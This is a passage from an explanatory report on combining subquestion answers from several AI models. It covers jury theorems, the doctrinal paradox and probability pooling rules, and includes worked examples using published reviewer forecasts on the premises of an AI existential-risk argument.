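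The pieces in Potash's test covered every possibility, so the persistent gaps between direct and assembled answers came from the models, not from an incomplete list. Some models tended to give direct answers that were higher than their own calculations, while others tended to give lower ones. A gap in one model is therefore weak evidence of a missing subquestion. A missing subquestion is more likely if several unrelated models give direct answers that all fall on the same side of the assembled ones, though multiplying many premises can also make the assembled answers too low.

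A gap between the direct and calculated answers doesn't show which to trust. In Potash's test, the calculated answer was closer to the truth in 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. *Operadic consistency* (2026) gives examples of both kinds of error. In one, a model correctly answered "Greek mythology" directly but reached "Corinthia" through the steps. In another, the steps led to the right answer, Laurence Olivier, while the direct answer was Clark Gable. Often both answers are wrong, as Madhwal and colleagues found in 67% of the disagreements they examined among the strongest models. A disagreement is therefore a reason to investigate the question or withhold an answer rather than simply switch methods.

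The designer should also let participants object to the list itself, for example by asking them whether the claim could be false even if every item on the list were true. In the medical trial, a model that had noticed the dropouts could answer yes and explain why. One objection may be a mistake, but if several different models name the same omission, the designer should add it to the list and ask every participant the new subquestion.

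Some models may accept any list of subquestions they are given. To test for this, the designer can remove an important subquestion from a list known to be good and count how many models notice. If few do, their acceptance of a new list is weak evidence that it is complete.

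## Yes-or-no subanswers

If the list of subquestions is complete and every subanswer is a yes or a no, simple probability shows how often each order gets the final answer right. This section's findings compare the two orders directly, but they are mathematical results for idealised participants, not results from testing AI systems.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The calculations rest on a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters answer a yes-or-no question, and each has the same probability p, above 0.5, of being right, independently of the others. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

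With three voters and p = 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.784. Five voters raise this to 0.837 and eleven to 0.922. If p is below 0.5, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

Some of the conditions can be relaxed. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that voters may differ in accuracy as long as their average is above 0.5, and that the majority can still beat a single voter when opinion leaders have some influence. But models that share many errors gain much less from voting.

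Pool-first applies the theorem to each part of a claim, while assemble-first applies it to the final answers. Each model is right about each part 70% of the time but can be right about the whole claim less than half the time.

### Three models

Suppose three models check a claim that needs both A and B to be true. Each model is right about each part with probability 0.7, and errors are independent across models and parts.

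If A and B are both true, pool-first is right when most models are right about each part, which has probability 0.784 × 0.784 = 0.61. Under assemble-first, a model accepts the claim only if it is right about both parts, which has probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. At least two of the three models accept it with probability 0.49³ + 3 × 0.49² × 0.51 = 0.49.

If A is true and B is false, pool-first goes wrong only when the majority is right about A and wrong about B. This happens with probability 0.784 × 0.216 = 0.17, so pool-first is right 83% of the time. A single model accepts the false claim "A and B" with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. At least two of the three models accept it with probability 0.11, so assemble-first is right 89% of the time.

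If both parts are false, pool-first accepts the claim with probability 0.216² ≈ 0.05. A single model accepts it with probability 0.3² = 0.09, and at least two models accept it with probability 0.02.

| Parts that are true | Pool-first right | Assemble-first right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 61% | 49% |
| Exactly one | 83% | 89% |
| Neither | 95% | 98% |
| Average, four cases equally likely | 80.7% | 80.9% |

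The average counts the middle row twice, because either A or B can be the true part.

The averages are close because the two orders disagree on only 6.6% of questions, and only when the evidence is almost perfectly balanced. With three models, a disagreement requires a two-to-one majority for A and another for B. Two opposing votes on each part cancel out, leaving one vote from a model that is right 70% of the time, so a part that had an even chance of being true beforehand now has a 70% chance. Both parts are then true with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. In these cases, pool-first answers yes and is right 49% of the time, while assemble-first answers no and is right 51% of the time.

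By the same reasoning, pool-first is better for three models if p² is above 0.5, which means an accuracy above about 0.71. At an accuracy of 0.6, assemble-first is right 73.4% of the time and pool-first 71.0%. That lead matters little, because ignoring the models and always answering no would be right 75% of the time.

The result also depends on how often the parts are true. With three models at an accuracy of 0.7, pool-first leads by 1.6 percentage points if each part is true 60% of the time and trails by about 1.5 points if each is true 40% of the time.

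Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, find that pool-first is better for every odd group size and every accuracy above 0.5 when accepting false claims and rejecting true ones are given equal weight as error rates. This differs from the near-tie because the near-tie averages over four equally likely cases, only one of which makes the claim true, so rejecting a true claim counts for less. With unequal weights, Alabert and Farré find that either order can be better.

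### Larger groups and the accuracy threshold

With five models at an accuracy of 0.7 and the four cases equally likely, pool-first is already more accurate than pooling final answers, at 85.0% compared with 83.6%. With 101 models, the majority on each part is wrong less than twice in 100,000 questions, so pool-first is practically always right.

Assemble-first with 101 models is also practically always right about false claims, but it accepts a true claim only 42% of the time. Each model accepts a true claim with probability 0.49, so the expected number of yes votes is 49.5, and a majority requires 51. Averaged over the four cases, assemble-first is right about 85% of the time.

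Adding still more models makes assemble-first worse. With 1,001 models, it accepts only 26% of true claims, and its average falls to about 82%. Hartmann and colleagues show that the average approaches 75% as the group grows, the same as always answering no.

The same calculation gives a threshold for any number of parts. A model that is right about each of m parts with probability p accepts a true claim with probability pᵐ. A large group accepts it only if pᵐ is above 0.5, so p must be above 0.5^(1/m).

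| Number of parts | Accuracy each model needs on each part |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.97 |

List proved that when every part is true, the probability that the two orders disagree approaches one as the group grows if the models' accuracy is above 0.5 but below this threshold, and approaches zero if their accuracy is above the threshold. The probability also approaches zero if any part is false.

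Pool-first needs an accuracy of only 0.5 with a large group of models, but with a small group it still does poorly on claims with many parts. If three models each have an accuracy of 0.7 and a claim has five true parts, pool-first accepts the claim 30% of the time and assemble-first accepts it 8% of the time. Adding models would fix this for pool-first but not for assemble-first.

Pool-first can even accept a claim that every model rejects. If a claim has three parts and each of three models rejects a different one, every part passes by two to one. If the models have an accuracy of 0.7 and each part has even odds of being true beforehand, the chance that all three parts are true is 0.34, so the accepted claim is probably false. List cites a similar case from a 1990 referendum in California, in which less than 6% of sampled voters supported the combination of results that won on three environmental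 propositions.

Small differences in accuracy have little effect on a small panel but a large effect on a big one. List compares groups whose members accept the whole claim with probability 0.49 or 0.51, and accept A alone or B alone with probability 0.2 each. With three members, the two orders disagree about 12% of the time in both groups. With 1,001 members, they disagree 74% of the time in the 0.49 group and 26% in the 0.51 group. Most panels of AI models are small, so the figures for three or five models are usually a better guide than the limits for very large groups.

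In *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, Liu and Xia (2021) extend List's results to any number of parts, any assembly rule and pass marks other than a simple majority. They let participants share underlying leanings in any pattern, as long as the random noise in their answers is independent. Under mild conditions, they find that as the group grows, the highest possible probability of a conflict is zero, shrinks exponentially, shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the group's size, or doesn't shrink towards zero.

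The calculations also assume that a model's errors on A and B are independent. List points out that the two orders disagree much less often when these errors are strongly correlated. In the extreme case, each model is either right about both parts or wrong about both, so it accepts a true claim with probability 0.7 instead of 0.49, and the two orders always agree.

### Right answers for wrong reasons

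Assemble-first does better on false claims partly because a model's mistakes can cancel out, as happened with model 3 in the medical-trial example. Mistakes can also cancel out in pool-first, but less often.

Bovens and Rabinowicz separate these lucky answers from answers reached for the right reasons. In the three-model example, pool-first gets both parts right, and so is right for the right reasons, with probability 0.784² = 0.61, whichever parts are true. When exactly one part is true, it is also right by luck another 22% of the time. Assemble-first produces no collective view of the parts, so Bovens and Rabinowicz credit it with the right reasons only if a majority of voters each judged both parts correctly, which happens 49% of the time. Assemble-first is right 89% of the time when exactly one part is true, so 40% of the time it reaches the correct answer without such a majority.

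Bovens and Rabinowicz find that, if only the final answer matters, assemble-first tends to do better when there are few voters, when they are not very accurate and when the parts are seldom true. Few voters and low accuracy produce more mistakes. Those mistakes can still lead to the correct answer when part of the claim is false, but not when every part is true.

Hartmann and Sprenger (2011), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, object that the comparison on the stricter standard was unfair to voting on complete sets of answers, because it required more than half the voters to support the same set and counted every other outcome as a failure. They compare pool-first with a rule that picks the most popular complete set, and with a much broader class of rules.

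They prove that pool-first is better at getting every part right than any other "unbiased" rule, meaning one that doesn't favour a yes or a no on any part. The theorem holds for any odd number of voters and any prior probabilities, provided the voters are equally accurate, are right more than half the time and err independently. If every set of answers is equally likely beforehand, the majority's answer to each part is the most probable one, and independence makes the combination of those answers the most probable set. The accuracy of an unbiased rule doesn't depend on which parts are true, so the result carries over to other prior probabilities.

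The theorem does not cover rules that use prior knowledge. A designer who knows that a part is rarely true could do better by requiring more than a bare majority to accept it. Hartmann and Sprenger also report that picking the most popular set is often only slightly less reliable than pool-first, and that it avoids endorsing a set that almost nobody supports.

### Participants who vote strategically

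The calculations so far assume that each model reports what it believes. In *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, de Clippel and Eliaz (2013) study voters who all want the correct decision and choose their votes to bring it about. Such a voter considers only the cases where its own vote would change the result, and may therefore vote against its own findings. De Clippel and Eliaz look for equilibria, patterns of voting in which no single voter could improve the expected result by voting differently.

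In this setting, pool-first can always do at least as well as assemble-first, because it can reproduce any equilibrium in which people vote on the claim itself. Those who would have voted yes on the claim say yes to every part, and those who would have voted no say no to every part. The result is the same, and de Clippel and Eliaz prove that this is also an equilibrium. Similar reasoning works for any assembly rule.

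Pooling subanswers first is sometimes strictly better than pooling final answers. In one example, three voters assess a claim that holds if at least two of its three parts hold. With the example's probabilities, honest voting on the parts gives the wrong decision 12.5% of the time, compared with 17.2% for the best strategy for voting on the claim itself.

In large groups, this advantage almost always disappears, because the error rate of voting on the claim also falls to zero when models vote strategically. Strategic voters can correct for a group that rejects too many true claims by sometimes voting yes despite their doubts. The 101 models in the earlier calculation rejected most true claims because they voted honestly, and any model that doubted one part voted no.

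Suppose each model whose honest vote is no has a 20% chance of voting yes instead. A true claim then gets an expected 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.2 = 59% yes votes, and a claim with one false part gets 0.21 + 0.79 × 0.2 = 37%. A majority vote with enough models would be right about both.

The results for small groups are also compatible. Three honest models do very slightly better with assemble-first than with pool-first when the four cases are equally likely. Strategic voters would do no worse with pool-first, because they could use it to copy what assemble-first does.

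Lowering the pass mark, the share of yes votes needed to accept a claim, gives honest models the benefit of strategic voting. Each model accepts a true claim 49% of the time and a claim with one false part 21% of the time, so the pass mark should lie between the two. With 101 models, accepting any claim that gets at least 36 yes votes is right more than 99% of the time. The weakness of assemble-first in large groups therefore comes from requiring a simple majority. Choosing a better pass mark requires an estimate of the models' accuracy, which pool-first doesn't need.

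### The impossibility theorem and compromise rules

List and Pettit's impossibility theorem shows that no voting rule can count everyone equally, decide every statement by the same standard using only the votes on that statement, and always avoid contradictions. In the example with three models, "A is true", "B is true" and "the claim is false" each have the support of two models, so a rule that meets the first two conditions must accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting them leads to a contradiction because the claim follows from A and B, and rejecting them does too because A and B would be false but the claim true.

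Some compromise rules let votes on one statement affect the decision on another. They originated in belief merging, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as combining several sources of information into one consistent whole. Gabriella Pigozzi applied the idea to group judgments. Her rule picks the consistent set of answers that contradicts the fewest individual answers. It is the version of Hartmann and colleagues' method in which a vote on the claim weighs the same as a vote on a part.

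Pigozzi and Hartmann, in *Merging judgments and the problem of truth-tracking*, illustrate this with seven judges. Three accept both parts, two accept only A and two accept only B. The table counts each group's disagreements with each possible result, including those about the claim.

| Possible result | Three who accept both | Two who accept A | Two who accept B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and the claim are true | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
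| Only A is true | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Only B is true | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| None is true | 9 | 2 | 2 | 13 |

The rule accepts the claim, as pool-first would, even though four of the seven judges reject it. But with the three models, the first three results tie at four disagreements each.

The rule's measured accuracy depends on how ties are counted. Pigozzi and Hartmann found in simulations that the rule clearly beat both orders in small groups, but they counted a tie as a success whenever the right set was among those tied, which favors the rule. Hartmann and colleagues later treated a tie between yes and no as a no. With that change, the rule gives the same final answers as assemble-first in groups of three or five. Alabert and Farré prove this for an equivalent rule, which accepts a claim if its supporters outnumber those who reject A and also outnumber those who reject B.

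In large groups, the compromise requires voters to be more accurate than pool-first does, but less accurate than assemble-first does. When both parts are true and voters have accuracy p, a share p of them accepts each part and a share p² accepts the claim. The compromise accepts the claim if p + p² is greater than one, which requires p to be above 0.618. Pool-first requires p to be above 0.5, and assemble-first requires it to be above 0.707.

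Hartmann and colleagues conclude that pool-first is the best of the three unless the group is small and its members are barely better than chance. In one test, with eleven voters at an accuracy of 0.7, pool-first stayed ahead even when accepting a false claim counted twice as much against a method as rejecting a true one. Each part was true 70% of the time in that test, which helped pool-first. With three models and parts equally likely to be true or false, the same weighting would favour assemble-first.

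### When any part is enough

Some claims hold if at least one part holds. For example, a program is insecure if it has flaw A or flaw B. It is secure only if it has neither, so the earlier results apply with yes and no swapped.

With three models at an accuracy of 0.7, pool-first correctly clears a program with neither flaw 61% of the time, compared with 49% for assemble-first. In a large group, assemble-first now risks false alarms. With 101 such models, it would call 58% of flawless programs insecure.

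Other assembly rules don't have such a predictable bias. Miyashita proves in *Premise-based vs conclusion-based collective choice* that, under majority voting, the assembly rule must require all the relevant parts to hold for pool-first to accept every claim that assemble-first accepts. Suppose instead that a claim needs any two of three parts. If one model accepts A and B, another accepts A and C, and the third accepts nothing, pool-first rejects the claim and assemble-first accepts it. If one model accepts only A, another accepts only B, and the third accepts all three, the results are reversed.

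When a claim mixes "and" with "or", the result of pool-first can also depend on how finely the designer splits the claim. Bovens and Rabinowicz describe a claim that requires "A or B" and also "C or D". A majority may reject each of A, B, C and D even though majorities accept "A or B" and "C or D". Pool-first then rejects the claim if it pools the four small parts but accepts it if it pools the two larger ones. Assemble-first gives the same answer either way if each model reasons consistently. A designer who uses pool-first should therefore decide how finely to split the claim before seeing any answers.

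### Conditions that favour each order

The table assumes honest answers, independent errors, simple majority votes and models that are right about each part more than half the time. Several conditions can apply at once and favor different choices.

| Condition | Favours pool-first | Favours assemble-first |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | Many, unless they are accurate enough for both orders to work | Few |
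| Accuracy in a small group | Well above 0.5 | Barely above 0.5 |
| All parts must hold | Claims are usually true, or rejecting a true one is the costlier error | Claims are usually false, or accepting a false one is the costlier error |
| Any part is enough | Claims are usually false, or accepting a false one is the costlier error | Claims are usually true, or rejecting a true one is the costlier error |
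| What must be right | Every subanswer | Only the final answer |
| Level of detail | Fixed in advance | Varies, or is hard to justify |

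## Subanswers given as probabilities

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how confident a model is. If one model gives A a 55% chance of being true and another gives it 95%, a majority vote counts both simply as yes. Probabilities keep that information, but they also give the designer more pooling rules to choose from. In the main example below, the same forecasts produce final answers from 1.2% to 11.2%, depending on the pooling rule and the order of the steps.

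### Four ways to pool

In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) imagine three epidemiologists who put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. The table shows four ways to pool such forecasts, where p₁ to pₙ are n participants' probabilities for the same event.

| Pool | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | 50% |
| Median | The middle value, or the mean of the two middle values if n is even | 60% |
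| Geometric mean | (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) | 44% |
| Log-odds pool | 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), where L is the mean of ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) | 49% |

An event with probability p has odds of p / (1 − p), so a probability of 80% means odds of four to one. The log-odds pool takes the geometric mean of the participants' odds and converts it back to a probability. For a single yes-or-no question, this gives the same result as rescaling the geometric means of the probabilities so that they sum to 100%. Here, the rescaling turns 44% for eradication and 46% against into 49% and 51%.

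The rules respond very differently to extreme forecasts. If one of three forecasters changed a forecast from 1% to 0.001%, the mean would fall by a third of a percentage point, but the geometric mean would fall by a factor of ten. The log-odds pool is about as sensitive as the geometric mean to forecasts near zero, and it is just as sensitive to forecasts near 100% as to those near zero. The median would not change if the other two forecasts were above 1%.

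The result of pooling with rescaled geometric means also depends on how finely the designer divides the possibilities. In another of Elkin and Pettigrew's examples, two people both give a 50% chance of no rain. One gives heavy rain a chance of one in six and light rain one in three, and the other reverses these. Pooling "rain" and "no rain" leaves the chance of no rain at 50%, but pooling "heavy rain", "light rain" and "no rain" raises it to just over 51%. The arithmetic mean gives 50% in both cases.

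### Averaging and independence

The mean has a different weakness, which is that it can make events look related when every forecaster considers them independent. Suppose one forecaster gives A and B a 90% chance each, another gives them 10% each, and both consider the events independent. Their probabilities for A and B together are 81% and 1%. Averaging gives 50% for A, 50% for B and 41% for both, whereas independent events would give 25% for both. The averages imply that B has an 82% chance if A happens, which makes A look like strong evidence for B.

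Elkin and Pettigrew present a theorem showing that this is the normal outcome. When two forecasters both consider A and B independent, a weighted average of their probabilities keeps A and B independent only if the forecasters agree about A, agree about B, or one of them has all the weight. The reason is that the results of the two orders differ by a covariance, which in this example is 0.16 (41% minus 25%).

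Assemble-first gives 41% here and pool-first gives 25%. To choose between them, the designer has to decide why the forecasters disagree. Perhaps one of them understands the whole subject better, and the designer doesn't know which. If A then happens, that is evidence that the more optimistic forecaster is the better one, and the probability of B should rise. A theorem by Howard Raiffa, which Elkin and Pettigrew also discuss, makes each forecaster's new weight proportional to the old weight times the probability the forecaster gave to A. The optimist's weight rises from 50% to 90%, and the weighted average for B becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

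But if knowing which system is right about A doesn't help predict which is right about B, the weights should stay equal and 25% is the better answer. This might be the case if A is about chemistry and B is about contract law.

### Premise-based pooling

A designer can also pool opinions about how the parts are related. In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, Dietrich and List (2017) divide events into basic ones, which they call premises, and combinations of premises. The group's probability for each premise depends only on the members' probabilities for that premise. The group then calculates the probabilities of combinations from the pooled premise probabilities and an estimate of how strongly the premises are correlated. That estimate can come from pooling the members' own estimates.

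For two events with pooled probabilities a and b and a pooled correlation r, the calculation is

P(A and B) = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

If both forecasters in the example consider A and B independent, r is zero and the result is 25%. If both think the correlation is 0.4, the result is 35%. The dependence in the final answer comes from what the forecasters think about how the events are related, not from their disagreement about how likely each event is. However, a pooled correlation can be impossible for some probabilities of A and B. If A has a probability of 90% and B has 10%, a correlation of 0.4 would make the probability of both 12.6%, which is more than the probability of B alone.

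Premise-based pooling can overturn a unanimous final answer. Suppose one forecaster gives 90% to A and 10% to B, another gives the reverse, and both consider the events independent. Each then puts the chance of both events at 9%, but averaging the premises first gives 50% for each event and 25% for both. Dietrich and List don't regard this as a defect, because agreement on a combination can be "spurious" when people disagree about all the premises behind it. A designer who cares only about the final number may reasonably regard it as one, since both forecasters could be well calibrated on the combined event.

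Logical connections between premises can limit the choice of pooling rule. Dietrich and List give an example with three premises: atmospheric carbon dioxide is above some threshold, a level above the threshold would cause ice-free Arctic summers, and Arctic summers are ice-free. Nobody can consistently accept the first two and deny the third. Dietrich and List prove that the only acceptable rule for premises connected like this is a weighted mean with the same weights for every premise, provided the group respects unanimous certainty that one premise implies another.

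Rules other than the mean can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and each of three forecasters gives 80% to a different candidate and 10% to each of the others. The median for every candidate is 10%, so the medians add up to only 30%. The mean for every candidate is one third, so the means add up to 100%.

If the premises are logically independent, as the two parts of the medical-trial claim are, the same conditions still allow the median and the log-odds pool. With three or more premises, both are ruled out again if the designer also wants the group to respect unanimous certainty about every combination. Even so, probabilities allow more rules than votes do. Dietrich and List note that with yes-or-no answers, similar conditions allow only a rule that copies one member.

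### Later steps need conditions

Many arguments are chains, in which a later step depends on an earlier one. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of finishing a drug trial by June, and the regulator has a 40% chance of approving the drug by December. If approval is impossible without the trial, the chance of both is 40%. Multiplying 50% by 40% gives 20%, which is wrong because the 40% already allows for the possibility that the trial runs late. The chance of approval *if* the trial finishes is 80%, and 50% × 80% gives the right answer. In general,

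P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B)

When the answer to a subquestion depends on a condition, a shared decomposition should state that condition in the question, for example "Assume that the trial finishes by June. How likely is approval by December?" Otherwise one participant may answer 40%, the overall chance of approval, and another 80%, the chance if the trial finishes by June, even though they agree on both probabilities. Averaging their answers would give 60%, which is neither probability.

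The order also affects how much influence each participant has. Pool-first with the mean gives everyone the same weight at every step. Assemble-first gives the same final answer as adjusting the weights at each step by Raiffa's formula, which makes a participant's weight proportional to the probability they gave to all the earlier steps together. A participant who thinks the trial will almost certainly run late therefore has very little influence on the chance of approval.

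### Nine reviews of a six-premise argument

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk provides a real set of forecasts for comparing the rules. It splits the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070, each conditional on the ones before it:

- *Timelines:* building AI systems that can plan and act strategically becomes feasible.
- *Incentives:* there are strong incentives to build them.
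- *Difficulty:* building safe versions is much harder than building unsafe ones that still look worth using.
- *Failures:* some of the systems seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
- *Disempowerment:* the problem grows until almost all humans permanently lose power.
- *Catastrophe:* this loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith published a spreadsheet of reviewers' probabilities. Nine outside reviewers gave a number for every premise, while three others skipped or merged at least one. This section uses the forecasts only as data for the arithmetic. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives each reviewer's own overall estimate.

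| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Difficulty | Failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Own overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 43.5 | 65 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11.4 | 12 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30.0 | 30 |
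| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9.0 | 9 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Anon 1 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2.3 | 2 |
| **Mean** | 61.9 | 67.2 | 52.2 | 57.6 | 53.3 | 83.8 | 11.2 | 13.6 |
| **Median** | 65 | 80 | 65 | 63 | 50 | 90 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Pool-first multiplies the pooled probabilities of the six premises, and assemble-first pools the nine reviewers' products. The next table gives the results with and without Thorstad, whose product is about one in 4.5 million.

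| Pool | Pool-first, all nine | Assemble-first, all nine | Pool-first, eight | Assemble-first, eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.6% | 11.2% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| Median | 9.6% | 3.5% | 10.9% | 6.3% |
| Geometric mean | 1.2% | 1.2% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Log-odds pool | 4.6% | 1.3% | 10.1% | 5.2% |

With the mean, assemble-first gives twice the pool-first result because reviewers who gave high probabilities to some premises tended to give high probabilities to others. For example, the correlation between difficulty and disempowerment is 0.91. But reviewers who gave higher probabilities to timelines tended to give lower ones to incentives, so after two premises the pool-first result is slightly higher, at 41.6% compared with 39.7% for assemble-first. After four premises it is lower, at 12.5% compared with 16.2%.

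The gap grows because the reviewers' weights change. By the last premise, assemble-first in effect gives Kokotajlo 41% of the weight and Lifland 29%, compared with 11% each under pool-first. Their two products make up almost three quarters of the sum of all nine. Pool-first gives 5.6%, which is exactly the average product across all 531,441 ways of taking each premise's number from any of the nine reviewers. Most of those combinations describe views that no reviewer held.

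Using the median reverses the gap, so pooling the premises gives a higher probability than pooling the products. Five of the nine reviewers gave less than 50% to at least one premise, but not always the same one. Anon 1 gave the highest probabilities for timelines and difficulty but the lowest for failures, at 10%. That 10% brings Anon 1's product down to 2.3% but barely affects the median for failures, which is 63%. Taking the median for each premise leaves out many such low numbers, and multiplying the medians gives 9.6%, which is higher than six of the nine reviewers' products. The median product is from Tarsney, who was at or below the median on every premise.

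The geometric mean gives 1.2% in either order, since it commutes with multiplication. But it also gives 87.4% for no catastrophe, so the two figures don't add up to 100%. The log-odds pool rescales them so that they do, but its answer then depends on the order. Under assemble-first it rescales only once, at the end, which changes 1.2% to 1.3%. Rescaling all six premises under pool-first raises the pooled figure for difficulty from 26% to 39%, and the final answer to 4.6%.

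### The effect of one very low forecast

Without Thorstad, the geometric mean almost quadruples, from 1.2% to 4.7%, while the mean of the products rises only from 11.2% to 12.6%. Most of the difference comes from Thorstad's estimates of 0.1% for difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment. If Thorstad's product had been ten times smaller, the geometric mean would have fallen by 23%, and the mean of the products would have barely changed. A zero from one reviewer on any premise would have made the geometric mean zero, whatever the other eight believed.

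This matters for AI models because a model can easily produce a probability like 0.1% without much evidence that it is 0.1% rather than 1%. A designer who uses the geometric mean or the log-odds pool should set the lowest and highest allowed forecasts in advance and check how much the result depends on those limits.

### Comparison with direct estimates

The reviewers' own overall estimates have a mean of 13.6%, a median of 3.5% and a geometric mean of 1.2%. These are close to the assemble-first results, but they are not much of an independent check. For eight of the nine reviewers, the overall estimate is nearly the same as the product, so they probably multiplied their numbers or adjusted them to fit. Kokotajlo's overall estimate is 65%, while his product is 43.5%. This difference accounts for almost all of the gap between the mean product of 11.2% and the mean overall estimate of 13.6%.

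Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. They first answered alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform and could revise their answers. In May 2023 their median forecasts for the six premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. Multiplying these gives about 0.2%. Their median forecast for the whole argument was 1%, five times as high.

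The product of the medians was well above the median overall estimate for the nine reviewers but well below it for the superforecasters, so multiplying medians has no consistent bias that a designer could correct for. The superforecasters' gap may have arisen because a different person supplied the median on each premise, or because individuals gave overall estimates that differed from the product of their own premise estimates. The medians alone can't distinguish these explanations.

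The same group also answered a shorter chain of questions with a later deadline. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200, which multiply to 2.4%. This figure isn't directly comparable with 0.2% because the dates and definitions differ, but the size of the difference shows how much can depend on the choice of subquestions.

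### Which average to use

People who have analysed Carlsmith's premises disagree about whether to use the mean of the probabilities or the geometric mean of the odds. The case for the mean is that, by basic probability, if the risk is equally likely to be 3% or 33%, the overall risk is 18%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 11%, and an insurer who based premiums on that figure would expect to lose money.

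By the same reasoning, if each of the nine reviewers has a one-in-nine chance of being right about the whole argument, the final answer is at least 43.5% / 9 = 4.8%, the contribution from Kokotajlo's product alone. Anyone who accepts a final answer of 1.2% or 3.5% must therefore think Kokotajlo has less than a one-in-nine chance of being right.

Supporters of the geometric approach reply that the mean can be a value nobody thinks is likely. If most plausible estimates are below 4% and a few are above 30%, a mean of 11% fits neither group, and low and high risks may call for quite different responses. This is a good reason to report the spread of the forecasts, but a weaker reason to replace the mean with another single number, because someone who has to act before learning which estimate is right still needs the overall probability.

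The log-odds pool makes more sense when the forecasts are noisy readings of the same evidence. Copies of one model may give 2%, 4% and 8% for the same event because their reasoning varies randomly, and such errors are often more evenly spread on a log-odds scale. The mean is the natural choice when the participants hold different theories and one of them may be right. Theories that cover all the premises favour taking the mean of the products, while unrelated errors across each participant's premises favour multiplying the means.

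None of these arguments shows which rule is most accurate in practice. Finding out requires testing the rules on questions with known outcomes, preferably including some about unlikely events, because they differ most for small probabilities.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics think that multiplying the probabilities of premises gives misleading answers whichever average the designer uses. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes the alleged mistake, in which someone lists several stages that must happen before an outcome, gives each a probability, multiplies them and gets a small number. The critics object that this can make almost anything look unlikely.

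The standard example is Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination. The forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave each a 50% chance, which implies a 1.6% chance of passing all six. After Trump had passed four, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets put it at about 75%. Arbital accepts that a low initial forecast may have been reasonable. The more likely error was to assume that a candidate who had passed four stages still had only an even chance at each of the remaining two.

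Silver therefore failed to condition fully on the earlier steps. This is easy to do because a forecaster who thinks a step is unlikely has to imagine being wrong about it and then work out what else would change. A model that receives each step in a separate call, without the earlier steps, can't condition on them at all.

People also avoid extreme probabilities. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that, because of this habit, a long enough list of stages can push any probability towards zero. A sceptic who wants a low answer also has a motive to add stages. Even small errors in each step can change the result a lot. If six steps each have a 95% chance, the whole chain has a 74% chance, but estimating each step at 85% lowers this to 38%.

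A list of premises can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares, another reviewer of Carlsmith's report, gave three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, for a product of 77%. Soares then called this result a bit too low, partly on suspicion of having committed the multiple-stage fallacy and partly because a catastrophe could happen without quite fitting all three premises.

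Carlsmith takes the objection seriously but thinks leaving a claim whole has a drawback too, because it can hide how many separate things must be true. His report includes a version with fewer premises and one that reverses the framing, so readers can see whether their answers change. Kaufman, whose step-by-step estimate about cryonics was one of Yudkowsky's examples of the fallacy, agrees that people can misuse the method.

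Splitting a claim can also raise the answer. If any one of six independent routes would be enough and each has a 10% chance, the overall probability is 47%. Overestimating each route at 20% raises it to 74%. The bias therefore depends on whether all the listed events must happen or any one is enough.

Switching between pool-first and assemble-first doesn't remove the fallacy, because both multiply the probabilities of the same premises. Pool-first with the mean can lower the final number further, as it did for the nine reviewers. A separate direct estimate is a better check, although Potash's test showed that it isn't reliably more accurate. The superforecasters' estimates of 1% and 0.2% fit what the critics would predict, but no outcome yet shows which forecast was better.

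### Pooling forecasts from AI models

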